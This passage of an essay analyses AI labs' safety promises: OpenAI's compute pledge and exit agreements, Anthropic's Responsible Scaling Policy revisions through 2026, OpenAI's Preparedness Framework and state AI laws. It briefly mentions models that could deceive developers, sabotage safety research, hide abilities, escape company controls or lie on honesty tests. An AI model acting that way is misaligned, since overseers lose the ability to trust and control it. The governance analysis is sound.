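Legislators, customers and rival labs could also have taken the pledge as evidence of OpenAI's priorities. A legislator might have seen less need to regulate a company that was devoting a fifth of its compute to controlling dangerous AI. In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent OpenAI a letter citing a "discrepancy" between Altman's public comments and reports of what the company had done. They asked about its whistleblower protections to help them judge whether the federal government needed to intervene, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record*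 (2024). But legislators could act only after insiders had talked, and OpenAI had given its insiders a strong reason to stay silent.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms that OpenAI set for departing employees. According to Piper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

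These terms made it less likely that a broken promise would come to light. Suppose ten people leave a lab that has broken a promise, and each independently has a 30% chance of disclosing the breach publicly. The chance that at least one speaks is about 97%. If an exit agreement cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that anyone speaks falls to about 40%. This lowers d, the chance of detection, so a smaller gain is enough to make it worthwhile for an opportunist to break its word.

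The secrecy probably made this worse. Outsiders who didn't know about the agreement could take former employees' silence as a sign that they had little to complain about. Once outsiders knew about it, they could infer much less from that silence.

Some people talked anyway, though Kahn's sources did so anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, equity or both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Risking so much money made his criticism more credible, because someone with only a minor grievance would probably have signed.

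Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In the statement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he also wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then obtained company documents that cast doubt on his account. One was a letter, signed by Kwon, telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, employees could not have known that it wouldn't.

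The agreements also worried people who wanted to regulate AI. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI that the agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to the government. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees publicly accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the agreements they had signed might be one reason.

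OpenAI told the senators that it would no longer enforce the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. This should make it easier to learn about future breaches from former employees. Current employees still risk losing their jobs if they speak out, and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 will have reminded them of that risk.

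### How OpenAI could have made the pledge checkable

OpenAI could have started by stating what total the 20% would be calculated from. It could have promised a fifth of all the computing it did each year, on both its own chips and rented ones. It would have needed to measure the work the chips did, because if it only counted chips, it could have met the target with its oldest hardware. A fixed amount based on its computing power in July 2023 would also have been checkable, but OpenAI should then have warned readers that this amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew.

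A schedule would have prevented OpenAI from postponing nearly everything until the fourth year. Alignment researchers may not be able to use a fifth of a company's compute immediately, so the share could have started at 5% and risen every six months. If the researchers had needed less than planned, OpenAI could have published the shortfall and explained it. If the first target had been due at the end of 2023, the team and the public could have learned about the problem months before Leike resigned.

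OpenAI might reasonably have wanted to hide its total compute from competitors, but a named auditor could have examined the records and published only the percentage. The company already reviewed its compute budget every quarter, so preparing figures for an auditor probably would have taken little extra work.

The auditor's hardest job would have been deciding what counted as alignment research. OpenAI's announcement listed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a current alignment technique. This technique trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which also makes ChatGPT more useful to paying customers, so a company could reach 20% largely by relabelling product work. OpenAI could have published a list of qualifying projects in advance and asked the auditor to report separately on any that also improved its products.

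## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's best-known safety commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is much easier to check than OpenAI's compute pledge. It has a long written text, version numbers and a changelog, so outsiders can see much of what the company promised and when it dropped a promise. Anthropic published the first version on 19 September 2023 and had issued eight more by July 2026. Some of the changes made the company easier to check, but others removed promises, including the promise to pause.

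### What version 1.0 promised

The policy was a frontier safety framework in which Anthropic grouped required safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company described in some detail ASL-2, for the models of the time, and ASL-3, for more dangerous ones. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because the models that would need them were several generations away.

The promise to pause followed from these levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the promise as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

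Anthropic also promised that by the time it was developing models that needed ASL-3, it would have defined which test results meant that a model needed ASL-4. This made the pause more believable, because a company that writes its tests after building a model can choose ones that won't trigger a pause.

Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped its staff would treat safeguards as a condition for launching a model and so develop them faster, and that other companies would adopt similar policies. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act too. It recognised that it might be unable to meet the highest levels alone, since they could require protection against attackers working for a state, but it hoped governments would be helping by then. The promise to pause was therefore partly a bet that others would act before it became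 very expensive to keep.

### Version 2.0 and the first admitted shortfalls

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog for every version, and in the entry for 2.0 the company stressed that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But it loosened many of the rules for deciding what that commitment required:

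- It replaced tests specified in advance, which its board had to approve, with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each danger threshold.
- It dropped fixed numbers, such as a sixfold safety margin for further scaling.
- It allowed six months between full assessments instead of three.
- It described many safeguards by what they should achieve and no longer listed specific measures.

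Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that quarterly deadlines had pushed its teams to test often instead of improving their methods. These reasons are sensible, but outsiders will struggle to judge whether a company made a good enough case, whereas they can easily check whether it ran a named test on time. The update also added a threshold for AI that could significantly speed up AI research, and new reports on models' capabilities and safeguards.

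Anthropic's page of policy updates listed four ways the company had fallen short of version 1.0. Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced the policy's autonomy tests with others it considered better. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case.

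These breaches were small, and Anthropic's disclosure of them is some evidence of good faith, since outsiders might never have learned of them otherwise. Less reassuringly, in two of the four cases the company then relaxed the rule it had broken, by extending the testing interval and dropping the margin.

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the company had kept its commitments. This seems fair for the period up to then, apart from the shortfalls Anthropic had already published. But the company had not yet had to meet its most demanding promises, and three weeks later it dropped one of them.

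### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had decided to drop its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, so keeping the commitment would have added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

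Anthropic's handling of this change falls somewhere between an announced revision and quiet abandonment. The company disclosed the change in the changelog at the back of the policy, but not on its updates page, where most people would look. There, it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and listed the new thresholds and the new promise to reconsider them, but not the promise it had dropped.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so its promise to have the ASL-4 tests ready was about to come due when the company withdrew it. In Anthropic's defence, it had done part of the work. In the same update, it said a model would need more than ASL-3 safeguards if it could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically accelerate AI progress. But almost a year later, the company still described its higher safety levels as "largely undefined".

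Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and changed a single footnote about security. ASL-3 requires a company to protect its model weights from theft. The old footnote made an exception only for theft by the most sophisticated employees working under a state's influence. Version 2.2 extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

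Anthropic openly announced this change as a "minor revision" and gave its reasons in the changelog. The main danger at this level was that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards. The company thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees would be able to steal the weights, so guarding against those employees would make little difference to the risk.

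I would put more weight on theft than that argument does, because one thief could post the weights online and give everybody permanent access.

Anthropic also didn't say in the changelog whether it could have met the old standard. The edit made no practical difference to the release if it could have. Otherwise, the old policy would have required Anthropic to hold Claude Opus 4 back, and the edit removed that requirement about a week before the release.

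### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise to hold back every dangerous model until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, it said, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

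The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plans | Its recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
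| Help expert teams make new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage organisations that rely on it | Describe the risk and its monitoring in public reports | Make a strong case that the AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate or dramatically speed up important research | Do ambitious security research, keep full records of AI development, assess alignment and publish reports | Make a strong case that no user, thief, employee or AI system will cause a catastrophe |

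Anthropic expected to meet its recommendations on known weapons and sabotage, but did not guarantee it. On automated research, it expected only to lead the industry in reducing risks. Its firm plans therefore fall furthest short of its recommendations on automated research, where the danger could be greatest.

Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND to illustrate why one company could not meet the highest standards alone. RAND judged that reaching its top security level, SL5, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. But for automated research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower. RAND's judgment about SL5 therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic could not meet the standard it recommends to others.

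### What replaced it

Anthropic now has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company says it will openly grade itself on these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. It may change them, but promises to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it.

Some of the goals are specific. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and it had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching. Another early goal,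 to launch some ambitious security projects, was even easier to meet, because a company can launch a project without achieving anything.

The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover what Anthropic's models can do, which safeguards protect them, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if rivals' models already pose similar ones. It must describe changes to its safeguards and any Roadmap goals it missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how the policy changed since the previous report.

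A high level of risk does not automatically stop Anthropic from going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make that decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must also approve the report. This is a real check on using rivals' behavior as an excuse, though both bodies are part of the company's own governance.

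Anthropic must get outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to assess the risk. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic's leaders and the trust decide whether the missing information matters enough to trigger a review. The policy relies partly on employees, who can compare the public report with a fuller one, to object if that decision is wrong.

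### The appendix on competitors

The promise to delay remains in an appendix, but it applies in only two situations, both involving highly capable models. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

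Under a third clause, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to catch up but would not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix doesn't cover the situation that people worry about most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would have no duty to delay in that case, however dangerous its own model was. A lab also rarely knows how close its rivals are or how well they protect their models, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies.

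There is still a good argument for conditional promises, because they protect a careful developer from a rival that promises nothing. But the developers in the race model by Han and colleagues knew who had signed and could punish cheats. Anthropic's appendix provides for neither, so a rival that wanted to bring the promise into force would first have to find a way to prove it was being careful.

### Whether the rewrite broke a promise

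Critics of version 3.0 say that Anthropic's employees had described the policy as binding and cited it when recruiting staff and persuading sceptics to trust the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) supports the first claim. Its opening sentence calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place. An ordinary reader would have taken that as a promise about the company's conduct, not just a description of its current plan.

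The policy plausibly also helped Anthropic recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why. He doesn't name the policy, but it was one of the company's best-known practices. Someone who joined in 2023 because of the promise to pause had given Anthropic more than two years of work by the time the company withdrew that promise, which is how we would expect a time-inconsistent promise to fail.

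Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such trials ended.

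This explains well why Anthropic failed to persuade others, but it is a weaker reason for ending the promise. When the company could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and it reports doing so at reasonable cost. A company can still follow a precautionary policy when the evidence is ambiguous, although the policy becomes more expensive because the company will sometimes prepare for dangers that don't exist.

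Anthropic's other two reasons were that governments had not acted and that it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of version 1.0, and California, New York and the European Union began to require such documents, but Anthropic could not count on its rivals to stop if it stopped. If a pause by one company would only let a less careful one take the lead, keeping the promise could make the world more dangerous. Someone who accepts this should want Anthropic to change the policy, but might still ask why the 2023 promise to pause did not depend on rivals pausing too.

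Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This is a strong point, because a weakened standard would have been much harder for outsiders to notice than an open rewrite, and Anthropic could have kept claiming a perfect record. Outsiders also learn more from a policy that a company openly revises than from one it publishes and ignores.

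The February rewrite did not breach the policy, which had from the start allowed Anthropic to revise it with its board's approval and after consulting the trust. Anthropic followed that procedure, published the new text and explained it. There is no public evidence that it had trained or released a model that version 2.2 would have forbidden.

Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if the person making it can drop it at will, because it does not bind them. Anthropic's original promise was a little stronger than that, since the company had to tell the public about any change. Under version 3.0, it must publish a new text no later than the day the text takes effect, so a counterparty may get no advance notice. Anthropic firmly promised only that it would not depart from the policy secretly. It kept that promise, and observers have reason to trust its disclosures more than its promises about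 what it will do years from now.

Earlier versions, starting with 2.0, included a narrower exception in a footnote. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without comparable protections, provided Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Anthropic could have kept its general promise and used this exception if needed, but it removed the promise before the situation arose.

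The effect of the rewrite on trust should depend partly on its timing. In the earlier example of keepers and opportunists, people gave a lab with no record a 65% chance of keeping its next promise, and 47% after one breach. Suppose keepers loosen a promise that is about to bind them in 20% of cases, and opportunists do so in 40%. One such revision would lower the estimate from 65% to about 57%, roughly half the drop caused by a breach. If both kinds of lab are equally likely to revise promises that are still far from binding, an early revision should leave the estimate at 65%.

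Version 3.0 is hard to place between these two cases. Anthropic made the change before it reached the higher levels, which is better than waiting until a finished model was ready to launch. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for automated research. Crossing that threshold would have required a detailed case about misalignment, not an immediate pause, and the company had already prepared a similar report as a precaution. Still, it could see that more demanding requirements might be close.

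The right to revise the policy would have been less damaging if Anthropic had promised that any loosening would take effect only after a year, or only for models it had not yet begun to train. Anthropic could still have corrected mistakes, and could have tightened the policy immediately, but it couldn't have escaped a requirement just as it came due. Employees and legislators would also have had time to respond.

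People judge Anthropic's overall record differently depending on what they expect of it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with making substantial sacrifices to take bold stands but finds other decisions deeply disappointing. He thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Being the best available may be enough for someone choosing which lab to work for, but a legislator deciding whether to rely on voluntary promises needs a higher standard.

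### Four revisions between April and July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months and announced each change in the changelog.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Redefined the threshold for automated research and made clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2, 29 April | Let the trust request outside reviews, gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers and required regular briefings for it | Stricter |
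| 3.3, 26 May | Changed the threshold for new weapons to ask whether AI could replace a world-leading specialist | Mixed |
| 3.4, 8 July | Narrowed the threshold for automated research, limited who must see unredacted Risk Reports and required Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed |

The change to the weapons threshold shows how hard it can be to tell whether a revision is stricter, because a model could meet either version's definition without meeting the other's. Version 3.0 covered AI that could significantly help an expert team, while version 3.3 covered only AI that could stand in for scarce experts through the whole process, which is a harder test to meet. But version 3.0 concerned weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, and version 3.3 included weapons about as damaging as COVID-19.

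Version 3.4 weakened one of the internal checks. Anthropic had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with a few redactions. The change is understandable, because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive, but it means fewer people can notice if a public report leaves out something important. Employees do have more freedom to speak than OpenAI's departing staff once had, because the policy bars non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns.

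Anthropic redefined the threshold for automated research twice. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It was unclear whether this meant doubling the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the pace of AI progress and gives an example. If a measure of AI development would normally grow 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace means it grows 81-fold in a year, which would normally take two.

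Under version 3.1, Anthropic would reach the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also reach the threshold if it came to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explained much of the increase. Version 3.4 added that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had seen without such help. It also required that the continuing trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, whereas earlier it was enough that the trend could do so.

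This made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of rapid self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the overall pace might not increase. The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic made the change one week before 15 July, the date for which the August Risk Report assessed its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by that date.

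### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned public share sale that it had met the threshold. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so the company had a stronger incentive to be accurate than it would in a blog post. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed on 2 November, it admitted that this had happened before and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

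The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as a particular model's abilities.

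Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for test scores, because by the time scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is months old. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Anthropic had also kept forecasts, among other material, out of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who followed the policy but not the share sale could easily have missed the news.

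Under version 3.4, Anthropic's plans for this threshold were to:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-equipped attackers
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings
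- become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounties
- publish its progress and findings in Risk Reports, subject to outside review

None of these plans required a pause. Anthropic had also just reported reaching the jailbreak goal for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

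It isn't entirely clear which of the policy's other duties now applied. The rules on compulsory outside review and the appendix on competitors refer to a highly capable *model*, but Anthropic had met the threshold because of its expected *pace of progress* and had not named any model that crossed it. A strict reader could conclude that neither applied yet. A more natural reading is that a company expecting such rapid progress should treat its next major models as highly capable, but Anthropic makes that decision itself.

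Version 2.2 also had a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. The definitions differ, and a forecast about future models might not have triggered the older rule. But if one of those models had crossed the threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have had to stop training or deploying it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could publish a Risk Report and continue, unless its lead over competitors or the competitors' precautions brought the appendix into force.

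On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He attached no threshold or test to that assurance, so outsiders could not know when it applied.

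## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the state laws that can enforce it

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but OpenAI still had a similar promise in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A month earlier, California had begun requiring large AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that broke such a promise could now face a fine as well as criticism.

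### High and Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model's abilities could lead to harm on that scale, and sets two thresholds in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training make a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
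| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

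Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must secure the model while developing it. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, since it could do damage before any customer used it. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until it specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

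This is less strict than it sounds, because OpenAI writes the specification itself and in April 2025 had not yet written one. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards for High models only. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it settles so little about how much assurance OpenAI needs.

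### The escape clause about rivals

The framework also has an escape clause. If another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It can do so only if:

- it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did
- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
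- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI had announced the permission in one sentence and the conditions in the next, and the critics focused on the permission.

There is a reasonable argument for the clause. Suppose a rival has already released a model that helps anyone attack a power grid. If OpenAI keeps strict safeguards on an equally capable model, it prevents much less harm, because attackers can use the rival's model, but it still loses customers who find the safeguards annoying. A lab that foresees this might refuse to promise anything. The clause makes a promise easier by limiting what the lab could lose by acting alone. It also lets outsiders distinguish a permitted exception from a breach. Under Anthropic's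 appendix on competitors, by contrast, the state of the competition can create a duty to delay rather than remove one.

Such a clause becomes a problem when every lab has one. Suppose five careful labs together create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and one drops its safeguards, raising the chance to 5%. Each of the other four would add only 0.3 percentage points by loosening its own safeguards, an increase it can call too small to be meaningful compared with 5%. All four could therefore loosen their safeguards without breaking their commitments, together adding 1.2 points, which is more than the original risk from all five labs.

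OpenAI's conditions slow this down but don't prevent it. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but that requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. Public acknowledgement helps customers, but it also gives the next lab evidence for invoking its own clause. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves. A better clause would require labs to consider the combined effect of all of them loosening safeguards at once, and would expire when the rival fixed the problem.

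### What the state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on AI companies with at least \$500 million in annual revenue (Fortune, 2026). They must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns and forbids misleading statements about compliance, as Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, so a customer or campaign group that spots a breach has to persuade that office to act.

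New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires companies with more than \$500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

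These laws make it riskier for a lab to break its commitments because an attorney general can investigate and demand internal records, which a customer usually can't do. They do much less to stop a lab from revising its commitments. In California, a company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't legally abandon a promise secretly but can still remove it openly. If the framework contains an escape clause about rivals, using the clause counts as following the framework. The law may still make the clause's conditions more believable, since a lab that secretly lowered its safeguards would be violating them.

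The fines are tiny compared with OpenAI's revenue. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives California's maximum as \$1 million per violation. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's revenue was \$5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That is about \$1 million every 23 minutes. A prosecutor might count several violations in one release, but even fifty maximum fines would total less than a day's revenue.

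Under the incentive condition described earlier, such a fine hardly changes what an opportunist gains by breaking its word, so the laws have to work mostly by making breaches easier to detect and more damaging to trust. An official finding that a company misled the public about safety could worry customers and investors far more than the fine, but only if an attorney general is willing to bring a case.

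### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came in early February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that this was the first launch it had treated as High in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. Within days The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards its framework required.

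The disputed safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The framework requires them for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model that is High in cybersecurity, so the dispute also depends on how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with High cyber abilities could also work independently for extended periods (long-range autonomy), and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

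OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. In describing the risks of High cyber abilities, OpenAI warns that a model that also has long-range autonomy might escape the company's controls. If the safeguards exist to prevent that, a model without such autonomy might not need them.

But the list of required safeguards contains no such exception. The appendix instead treats lack of autonomy as one way to satisfy the requirement, which OpenAI can establish with tests showing that the model can't act autonomously. On this reading, OpenAI had to demonstrate that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy rather than assume it. The company had run indirect tests and asked its experts, but acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project added that a weaker OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks on its own. The watchdog seems to have the better argument, although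 a court might hesitate to punish a company over a badly drafted table.

OpenAI's case was less persuasive because it explained its interpretation of the rule in a safety report published alongside the model, when a stricter reading would have delayed the launch. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plan and change it when they need to. OpenAI could have amended the sentence a week earlier, which would have left critics much less to object to.

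Punishing OpenAI could, however, discourage companies from labeling models as a precaution, as OpenAI did when it classed this one as High. If a precautionary label exposes a company to fines, the company has a reason to wait for definitive evidence next time. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure, which arose before any state could fine the company.

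Google faced a similar complaint the same month. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that the existing evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done more. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model.

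In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, and reported no enforcement action. Other labs can't tell a confidential investigation from inaction, so they should treat the office's silence as weak evidence that breaches go unpunished. If the silence continues for years, they will reasonably give it more weight.

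### Whether enforceable promises become vaguer

A law that fines companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. Critics could easily challenge this because xAI had published a number. A lawyer worried about fines might advise the company to replace the number with a promise to "consider honesty carefully". Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's work on treaties supports this expectation, because parties that fear penalties tend to sign agreements that require little change.

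Two labs wrote separate documents to comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI (2026) followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, less than four months after the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. OpenAI names this document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California law.

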